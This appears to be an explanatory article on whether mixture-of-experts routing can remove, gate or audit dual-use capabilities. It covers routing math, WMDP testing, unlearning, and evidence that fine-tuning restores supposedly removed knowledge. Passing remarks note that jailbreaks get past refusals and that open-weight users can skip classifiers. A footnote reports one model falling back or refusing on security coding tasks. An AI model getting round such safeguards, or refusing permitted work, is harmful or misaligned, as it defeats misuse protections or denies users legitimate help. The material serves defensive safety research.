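# Can Expert Routing in Sparse Models Support Capability Removal and Auditing?

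## How a mixture-of-experts model works and why it invites removal by expert

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. Most of the largest language models with public weights now have this design. Developers adopted it to save computation, since the model can store a great deal while using only a small part of its parameters at a time. The design also interests people who worry about misuse. If a model's knowledge of how to engineer a virus sat in a handful of identifiable experts, a developer could switch those experts off, delete them, reserve them for trusted users or log whose requests activate them. Whether any of this is possible depends on what the experts contain and how the model selects them.

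### From one feed-forward block to many experts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step mixes in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately by multiplying it with large learned matrices. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector carries forward what earlier layers added. The feed-forward matrices hold a large share of a layer's parameters, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, and many researchers think they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

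A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer, and every token goes through all of it. An MoE model replaces that block, in some or all layers, with separate feed-forward networks called experts. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), every token first passes through the same attention step, then a router activates the experts that best match the token, and finally the layer computes a weighted sum of those experts' outputs.

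The router is small. It holds one learned vector per expert, and an expert's score for a token is the dot product of that vector with the token's vector. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, the dimensions its developer reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) imply that a typical layer has about 2.8 million router parameters and about 25 billion expert parameters. According to *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the router also gets no direct signal about what each expert can do, and improves only by indirect trial and error. Nobody assigns subjects to experts, so any division of labor among them is a by-product of training the model to predict the next token.

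With the scores in hand, the layer keeps the k highest and ignores the rest, a rule known as top-k routing. In the version that *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) sets out, the whole computation is

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here x is the token's vector, g_i is the router's vector for expert i, and s_i is that expert's score. T is the set of k experts with the highest scores, w_i is the weight of expert i, E_i(x) is what that expert computes from the token, and y is the layer's output. The middle formula, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Experts outside T do not run for this token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes explicit that neither their outputs nor their scores enter the result.

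Many models add one or two shared experts, which process every token. The usual rationale, repeated in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), is that shared experts capture common features and leave the routed ones free to specialize. However, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tested a shared expert for *OLMoE*, a fully open model with published training data and code, and left it out. Shared experts complicate removing knowledge by expert, because the router does not control which tokens pass through them.

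### Disabling one expert out of four

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with k = 2, and the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for some token. An operator then disables A, which means blocking it while the model runs and leaving its weights in place.

| Expert | Score | Weight, all experts available | Weight, A disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.62 | blocked |
| B | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
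| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Before A is removed, the layer picks A and B and returns 0.62 E_A(x) + 0.38 E_B(x). Removing A makes B and C the top two, so the layer returns 0.62 E_B(x) + 0.38 E_C(x). The weights are the same because the softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, and in this example the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to B. If the gaps differed, the weights would change but still add up to 1.

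So disabling an expert reroutes a token, and the layer still produces a full-strength output, but with different experts contributing. Little changes if C learned much the same things as A. If C learned something unrelated, the token receives a contribution that the model never combined with it in training, which may damage harmless abilities too. The altered output also feeds the next layer, where the router may now choose different experts.

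The effect of blocking an expert depends on how the operator does it. OLMoE computes the softmax over all experts before it picks the top k, which in the example gives A and B weights of 0.49 and 0.30. If the operator blocks A after the softmax, B stays at 0.30 and C is included at 0.18, so the layer's whole contribution shrinks. If the operator blocks A before the softmax, B and C get 0.59 and 0.36. If the operator instead sets A's parameters to zero and leaves the router alone, the router still picks A, A returns zero, and only 0.30 E_B(x) remains. Deleting both A and its entry in the router gives the same output as blocking A before the softmax, but nobody can reverse the deletion from the edited file.

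### Load balancing

If nothing corrects it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Experts that receive tokens early in training improve, so the router scores them higher and sends them still more, while the others stay idle. Uneven traffic also slows computation, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the rest must wait for an overloaded expert to finish.

The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. The load-balancing loss is an extra term that grows when a few experts receive most of the tokens. Its common form is N Σ f_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even spread yields 1, and sending every token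 to one expert with probability 1 yields 4. Muennighoff and colleagues add this term to the prediction loss with a weight of 0.01.

Newer models often also balance the load by adding a bias to each expert's score. Training raises the bias of experts that get too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that get too many. DeepSeek-V4 combines this bias with a small balance loss, weighted at 0.0001, that discourages extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 128 routed experts, describes a similar combination and notes that DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5 also use one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead sets the allocation in its Kimi K3 model directly from the distribution of router scores (Kimi, 2026).

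All of these methods balance the number of tokens each expert receives, regardless of subject. In a perfectly balanced layer with 256 experts and 8 active, each expert processes about 3% of all tokens. Text on dangerous virology makes up far less than 3% of an ordinary training corpus. Even if every such token reached the same expert, most of the tokens that expert processed would be about something else, and deleting it would also remove what it contributes to them. Balancing within a sequence also discourages the router from sending a long document on one subject to only a few experts. Real layers are not perfectly balanced, so balancing does not rule out the neat division by subject that the word "expert" suggests, but it does work against it.

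### The models that have this design

DeepSeek-V3, as Raschka describes it in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer. Each token uses 8 of them plus 1 shared expert, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. These proportions have become typical. Tencent's *Hy4 preview* and the model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) have the same expert counts, though Kimi's K3 has 896 routed experts. Google's Gemma 4 allows a rare direct comparison because it comes in dense and MoE versions. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that the MoE version uses 3.8 billion parameters per token and scores 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, while the dense version has 31 billion parameters and scores 85.2.

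| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Routed experts per MoE layer | Active routed experts | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Hy4 preview | 770 billion | 49 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | Tencent |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
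| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Gemma 4 (MoE version) | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 | Raschka |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |

According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by training K3 further, keeps K3's expert layout. The gallery also shows that shared experts are far from universal. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026, for example, activates 8 of 256 experts and has no shared one. The dense models in the gallery released from late April to November 2026 all have 33 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of closed models publish less, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts.

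The counts in the table are per layer. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 17 in one layer has no special connection to expert 17 in the next. Hy4 preview has 77 MoE layers and 19,712 routed experts in total, while Kimi K3 has 92 MoE layers and more than 82,000 routed experts. In a single layer with 256 experts, there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8. A capability could therefore depend on a combination of experts, none of which looks remarkable alone.

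### Dual-use knowledge and three tasks for experts

Dual-use knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on joint research with the company AE Studio, gives cybersecurity and virology as examples. Knowledge of cybersecurity can help someone patch a critical flaw or exploit it, and knowledge of virology can help someone create a vaccine or design a pathogen. A developer would like to restrict such knowledge without weakening the model's other capabilities, and still give trusted people access to it.

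Developers mostly control behavior. They train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Some also allow sensitive uses for vetted account holders. These measures don't change the knowledge stored in the model, and Anthropic accepts that a determined attacker may still jailbreak a model, getting past its defenses to reach that knowledge. The safeguards can also interfere with ordinary work. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, which includes cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell back from its normal operation on 13 of 80 tasks and refused one, and 10 tasks triggered the cyber guard of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a footnote to Kimi's K3 results. Safeguards are weaker still for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier.

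A control inside the weights would protect in a different way, because a clever prompt cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. Developers can already get some of this protection by filtering hazardous text out of the training data, but filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology would need a second model, and Anthropic considers training two models prohibitively expensive at the frontier. An MoE model seems to offer a cheaper option because it is already divided into experts that an operator can block individually. People want to use these experts for three separate purposes, each of which rests on different assumptions.

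Removing a capability has the most demanding requirements. The knowledge must sit in a small number of experts that hold little else the model needs. No second copy may remain in the attention layers, the shared experts, any remaining dense layers or the experts used in place of the removed ones. A little further training must also not be enough to rebuild the capability. Anthropic suggests that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any such method to separate them cleanly.

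Granting a capability to only some users requires the same separation, and the developer must be able to turn the experts on or off for each request. The model has to perform fully with them on and safely with them off, perhaps for two customers whose requests reach the same server in the same second. Disabling the experts is enough as long as the developer runs the model and users have no access to the weights. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because the experts are still in the file and anyone can re-enable them.

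Auditing is less demanding than removal in one respect, because an expert can be a good indicator of virology even if the facts of virology lie elsewhere in the model. An auditor would work from a routing record, a log of which experts processed which tokens and with what weights. The auditor needs a routing pattern that appears whenever someone draws on the capability, in any language or phrasing, and is rare in harmless requests. The pattern must also survive the developer's next update, or the auditor must map the experts again. Some layers are of little use for auditing. In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's identity alone. A token therefore goes to the same experts in a computing manual as in a paper on influenza, and a record of those layers gives the auditor no information beyond the text itself.

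## How to tell whether a capability is gone

When a model fails a test on virology, the knowledge may have been removed from its weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but the test does not bring it out. The difference matters most once the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further, which tends to bring suppressed knowledge back. An evaluator can tell the two apart with a series of five tests, starting with the one that takes the least work.

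### Accuracy on the subject to be removed

The evaluator first asks the model questions about the forget set, the data whose influence is meant to be removed. These questions usually come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, and a model that guesses on all of them will score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 19 runs out of 20. A score far below that range is no better evidence of removal than one inside it, because a model must still recognize the right answers to avoid them reliably.

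Scores above 25% can mislead too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they showed three language models the options without the question, each model scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. The researchers therefore report results on the other 868 questions separately. They also use a cloze format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator computes how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

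If the model's accuracy is low in both formats, even with solved examples in the prompt, someone probably can't get the knowledge just by asking.

### Damage to other abilities

Wrecking the whole model would also lower its WMDP score to 25%, so evaluators check performance on a retain set, which is data on which performance must not drop. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge in 57 subjects. A steady MMLU score rules out general damage but can hide damage to a few subjects. If a model loses 30 points on each of two biology subjects and nothing elsewhere, its average across equally weighted subjects falls by only about 1 point.

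Adjacent subjects need their own scores for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from 53 subjects mostly unrelated to biology. They leave out virology and medical genomics because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. No test can settle how much ordinary virology a model may lose, so someone has to decide.

Methods that disable or delete experts also need a control in which the evaluator removes the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers and repeats this over several draws. Suppose that deleting 20 chosen experts lowers WMDP-Bio from 80% to 60% and MMLU from 75% to 68%. If random sets of 20 lower them to 62% and 69%, the chosen experts are hardly more specific to biology than random ones. If random sets leave WMDP-Bio at 78%, the chosen experts matter more than most, but possibly only because they process many tokens of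 every kind. To rule that out, the evaluator can draw the random experts from those that process a similar number of tokens. For methods that retrain weights instead of deleting experts, a comparable control is to run the same procedure on a harmless subject and check whether WMDP-Bio still falls.

### Training the model again

The fifth test, relearning, usually takes more resources than the other four. The evaluator fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a fairly small dataset) and measures how fast the capability returns. A fast return suggests that the capability was suppressed rather than removed. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back.

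Much of the early evidence came from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. In 2024, Deeb and Roger, and separately Łucki and colleagues, reported that unlearned models could quickly recover the knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites both for the finding that a few examples can be enough to restore it. The experiments were small. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the longest fine-tuning run was 1,570 steps for Deeb and Roger and 3,000 for Łucki and colleagues.

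The choice of fine-tuning data affects what the test can show. Fine-tuning on text about dangerous biology simulates an attack by someone who has such text, but it may also teach the model facts it never knew. If virology knowledge returns after training on unrelated text, it must have been in the weights all along, because that text could not have taught it. A compromise is to train on some facts from the forget set and test on others that cannot be inferred from them.

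The amount of fine-tuning matters just as much. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on 512 sequences, about 0.5 million tokens, to represent an attacker with limited resources. O'Brien and colleagues use 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many. A method can pass the smaller test and fail the larger one, so a claim that a removal "resists fine-tuning" is hard to interpret unless it states how many tokens were used and what they were about.

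### Three measures

Raw scores are hard to compare between models that started at different levels. The first measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a method removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{original} - \text{after removal}}{\text{original} - 25}$$

Another gives the share of that removal that survives fine-tuning:

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\text{original} - \text{after fine-tuning}}{\text{original} - \text{after removal}}$$

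Suppose a model scores 80% on WMDP-Bio, falls to 30% after unlearning, and returns to 70% after fine-tuning. Chance is 25%, so unlearning removed 50 of the 55 points above chance, or 91%. After fine-tuning, the model is only 10 points below its original score, so 20% of the removal survived. Reporting only the 91% would make the unlearning look successful.

The second figure can make a weak method look effective. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and recovers to 76% after fine-tuning, 80% of the removal survived, but the method had removed only 9% of the above-chance accuracy. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of the original capability still missing after fine-tuning, which is 18% in the first case and 7% in the second.

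A real case looks much like the first. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, to the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, then rose to 78.3% after 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. RMU had removed 67% of the above-chance accuracy, but only an eighth of that reduction remained after fine-tuning. So the quick recovery seen in 2024 also occurs in a recent MoE model.

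The third measure, the compute ratio, needs no questions. Roland and colleagues train a baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on, say, virology papers falls during training. They then find the point in that training at which the baseline predicted those papers as well as the edited model does now:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{baseline training needed to reach the edited model's loss}}{\text{baseline training needed to reach the baseline's final loss}}$$

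Suppose the baseline's loss is 3.0 after a tenth of its training, 2.7 after half and 2.6 at the end. An edited model with a loss of 2.7 then has a compute ratio of 0.5, and one with a loss of 3.0 has a ratio of 0.1. The gap between 2.7 and 2.6 is small, but the baseline needed half of its training to close it, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. One weakness of the measure is that some of the loss on a virology paper comes from how scientific papers are written. Roland and colleagues therefore put papers from other fields into the general training data, so that a difference in the ratio reflects the subject and not the format.

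### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Any model can learn virology with enough training data, so when a capability returns after fine-tuning, the evaluator needs to know how much of it was recovered and how much was newly learned. The evaluator can compare the edited model with a second model of the same design, trained from the start without the dangerous text. If the edited model learns faster than this filtered model under the same fine-tuning, some of the knowledge was probably still there. If both learn at the same rate, the capability more likely came from the fine-tuning data. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models of this kind the gold standard for access control.

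*Deep Ignorance* gives the most detailed account of what models trained on filtered data can do. O'Brien and colleagues trained dense models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same until the last 50 billion tokens, when it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept some of them.

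| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions solvable from the options alone | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio in cloze format | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

On the 868 harder questions, the strong filter removed 47% of the above-chance accuracy. In cloze format, the filter removed all of the above-chance accuracy. Both results come from the same model, so whether a capability appears to be gone can depend heavily on the test format. The cloze score is probably the better guide to what the filtered model knows, because a model that sees the answer options together can still use general biology to rule out implausible ones.

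The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so tests at that stage gave little reason to prefer either. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text. The circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, even though the text was not about biology, while the filtered models did not improve on WMDP-Bio. The filtered models also held up well against 10,000 steps of training on the biology papers themselves, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood.

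Even so, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly if an attacker has much more data or compute than their own test allows.

### Limits of the comparison

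A model trained on filtered data scores above zero even on what was filtered out. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines. The model still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on deadline stories, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. A removal method should come close to the filtered model's score, but it need not reach zero.

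The comparison is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, and their models are very small by current standards. Nobody is likely to train a trillion-parameter model a second time just to check an edit. Jin and colleagues start from models that are already trained, and compare their results with those of nine unlearning methods instead. That can show which method leaves a model that relearns the material most slowly, but not how close any of the edited models comes to one that never learned it.

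The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labeled test set, but in a version of the set that included web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A filtered model therefore lacks some knowledge of ordinary biology too. It can still use dangerous facts that someone supplies. The filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such papers itself.

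Facts are also easier to filter out than skills. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The earlier K3 had scored 33.3%, so further training raised the score by 57 points with the material and 48 without it. Random guessing would score practically zero on such a test, so the cuts removed only about 10% of the capability.

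Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3 and started with whatever K3 already knew, so it is not a filtered model in the sense of *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security data only from the later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning, and kept general coding tasks in both. Filtering from the start might have lowered the score further. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it, and it is hard to see how a filter could remove one ability and leave the other.

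### What multiple-choice tests miss

WMDP tests knowledge of facts chosen to be related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A typical biology question is which mutations researchers observed when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the test does not measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require a model to interpret images and use tools over many steps.

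Moonshot's hacking test is much closer to real hacking than a multiple-choice test is. According to Maier, the model gets a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets include recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel. British and American government evaluators went further and had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step task. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Evaluators cannot tell from a multiple-choice score where in such an attack a model gets stuck.

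A model with a low WMDP score can therefore still be dangerous, particularly in cybersecurity, where success depends largely on general programming skill and the model can look up missing facts. A high score can also overstate the danger, because a model that knows the answers may not be able to carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both use WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge, so their results are evidence about the removal of facts. To show that a model can no longer carry out an attack, an evaluator would have to repeat the same sequence, including the relearning test, with practical tasks.

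## What experts specialize in

To look for the experts behind a subject, a researcher runs labeled text through the model, such as papers on virology, court rulings and computer code, and records which experts the router picks for each token. The researcher then compares how often the router picks an expert for virology with how often it picks that expert for text in general. The ratio of the two is the expert's lift:

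$$\text{lift}_{i,d} = \frac{f_{i,d}}{f_i}$$

Here f_{i,d} is the share of tokens from domain d that reach expert i, and f_i is the share of all tokens that do.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, so an average expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. If one expert processes 40% of the virology tokens, its lift is 3.2 (40% / 12.5%), which is a strong preference. The other 60% of virology tokens are processed only by other experts in that layer. If one token in a thousand comes from virology, virology makes up only 0.32% of the tokens this expert processes (0.1% × 3.2). A high lift is a good reason to examine an expert more closely, but it doesn't show how much of virology the model handles elsewhere or what else the expert does.

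### The answer depends on the measure and the unit

Selection counts treat all chosen experts alike, although the router may give one a weight of 0.6 and another 0.02. Some researchers therefore average the weights. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) does this for Hebrew and English text and counts an expert as language-specific if the relative difference between its mean weights for the two languages is more than 10%. It classifies 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model as language-specific, compared with 26.6% in a Nemotron model. Both figures are based on averages across layers of experts with the same index, even though these experts are unrelated, which probably hides some language specialization.

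Weights can mislead too, because an expert with a high weight may return a vector close to zero and change almost nothing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) multiplies the weight by the length of the expert's output vector. The product measures how far the expert moves the token's vector. A large movement may still make no difference to the answer if later layers cancel it. To test an expert's importance directly, a researcher has to change its contribution and see how the model's output changes.

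Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared frequency with causal importance in three older MoE models. They gave the models lines of TV dialogue to label by emotion, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems. Their "domain experts" are the ones that the router picks often and with certainty, according to the score

$$S_i(D) = \bigl(1 - H_i(D)\bigr)\, A_i(D)$$

where A_i(D) is the share of inputs from domain D that activate expert i, and H_i(D) is the average of −p log p over those inputs, with p the expert's weight. To find "driver experts", they shift the router's scores by one unit and measure how much the probabilities of the model's next token change. An expert can belong to both groups.

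On the emotion task, DeepSeek-MoE labeled 60.8% of the lines correctly. Scaling down the scores of its domain experts reduced this to 55.6%, and scaling down those of its driver experts reduced it to 51.5%. In Mixtral, the domain experts had the larger effect, with accuracy falling from 51.4% to 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for driver experts. Neither measure reliably identified the experts that the task depended on most. The certainty term also has a flaw. Because −p log p is close to zero for very small weights as well as for weights near 1, an expert that the router often picks with a tiny weight counts as a confident choice.

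Two subjects can use the same expert but different neurons inside it, and a count of experts would not show this difference. Neurons are the intermediate numbers an expert computes. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 of them, and each neuron adds its own vector to the expert's output. Counting experts one at a time also misses subjects that depend on a combination of experts.

Ordinary text has no correct answer to check these measures against. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that experts separate neatly in experiments on artificial data with well-defined clusters, but that nobody knows whether they also do so on real language.

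### Early findings, from Mixtral to OLMoE

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) checked whether experts in Mixtral 8x7B specialize in subjects such as biology and philosophy. The model has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token. They took text from the Pile, a large collection sorted by source, and counted how often each expert was selected in the first, a middle and the last layer. The counts were nearly the same for scientific papers from arXiv, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers. Only the counts for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed, and the difference was slight.

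The form of the text had a clearer effect. The router always sent indentation in code to the same experts, and often did the same with the word "self" in Python. Neighboring tokens also tended to share experts. In biomedical abstracts, consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert in the middle layer 24.6% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected from random assignment.

OpenMoE, an open model that Xue and colleagues described in the same year, showed a simpler pattern in which the router usually sent a given token to the same expert whatever the context. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) followed this up in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, which studied how routing relates to grammar in six models. They trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech using only the list of experts that had processed it, and the predictions were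 correct 75% to 89% of the time. Guessing the most common part of speech for each word would score 91%, but that method uses the word itself, which the classifier was not given.

They also found that in OLMoE, the 8 experts in a layer that process the most tokens of a given part of speech handle 48.8% of those tokens on average, compared with 12.5% if the tokens were spread evenly across all 64. This overstates specialization somewhat, because experts that process many tokens of every kind would account for part of the gap.

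Muennighoff and colleagues, who built OLMoE, reported clearer differences between domains. The model routed text from different sources to markedly different sets of experts, and individual experts also tended to process particular vocabulary. One possible reason for the contrast with Mixtral is that OLMoE has eight times as many experts per layer. Another is that Mixtral's experts may have started out identical. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think they were probably copied from a dense model's feed-forward block, which would have left them much alike.

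*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found that specialization by topic also depends on how the router assigns text. In its experiments, experts specialized weakly by topic when the router chose them once for a whole sequence, and not at all when it routed each token separately, as nearly all current models do.

What experts specialize in is also unsettled for newer models. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the comparison across the Pile with OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They found that the mix of sources an expert receives is close to the mix in the whole collection.

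### The dispute of 2026

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 MMLU subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law, and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain and layer, they listed the k experts with the highest average weight. They then measured the overlap between each pair of domains as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 0.78, so a typical pair of domains had at least seven of its top eight experts in common.

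The committee consists of the experts that consistently rank high in more than 80% of the domains. In the layers the researchers highlight, it has two to five members and receives 30% to 70% of the router's weight. It appears even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts for common processing.

The result depends heavily on which token the researchers measured. By default they recorded routing only at the last token of each question, which in a multiple-choice prompt is probably much the same for every subject. The inequality they found between experts is consistent with this. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one expert receives everything. OLMoE's coefficient was 0.896, and it would be 0.875 if the same 8 of its 64 experts shared all the weight equally. OLMoE's developers trained it to balance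 load across its experts, so it is unlikely to send ordinary text almost entirely to an eighth of them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. Small committees formed again, but most of their members were different. In the 14 layers for which the researchers list committees on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 members on web text also belonged to the MMLU committee of the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts serve as a common core. Blocking the committee in a single layer reduced the model's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The researchers did not block other, equally busy experts, so the drop does not show that the committee matters more than they do.

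Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing through geometry. A router only multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. If R is the router's matrix, with one row per expert, then for two tokens x and x′

$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors get similar router scores. A tighter version of this result has been proved using only the directions in which the model's vectors vary most, and tests on five models confirm the pattern. But tokens with very different vectors can also get the same scores if they differ only in directions that the router ignores.

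On this account, domain affects routing across large collections of text. Mathematical web pages have different vectors from general ones, so they reach different experts. At a finer level, subject is a poor guide to which experts a text will activate. The researchers compared the experts activated by solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 reasoning models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. The overlap was no higher than between one model's solutions to different problems. A model's way of writing influenced routing as much as the problem it was solving.

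They also found that routing while a model reads a prompt does not predict routing while it writes the answer. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts, and the patterns diverged only as the model answered. The researchers suspect this happens because gpt-oss begins its reasoning in a fixed way, since they saw no comparable effect in a model without reasoning. A similar effect may have contributed to the standing committee, because that result comes from the end of the prompt.

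Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic about understanding single experts. They collected the passages in which an expert changed the token's vector most, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of what the expert does. The descriptions are more specific than a subject area. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and a third continues legal and patent text. A second language model used each description to separate passages that activate the expert from passages that do not. For most experts, its F1 score was above 0.8, where 1 means it found every activating passage with no false alarms.

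They tested 30 of these descriptions further by generating sentences in which the described expert should help predict a particular word. In most cases, the expert ranked among the eight largest contributors in its layer. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight mostly means that the router picked the expert. Chance would put an expert there only 12.5% of the time, so the result suggests that the descriptions predict routing well. It is weaker evidence that they describe everything the expert does.

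Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert can't be described by a single job. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a token's vector into thousands of features with recognizable meanings. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict when the router picks it, and they sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. Random features would cover about 16.6 groups, so an expert's features are only loosely related. One expert responds to both medical conditions and electronic components, and another to both C++ directives and herbs and spices. However, with about 50 groups, a broad subject such as medicine could span several, so an average above 1 does not by itself rule out specialization by subject.

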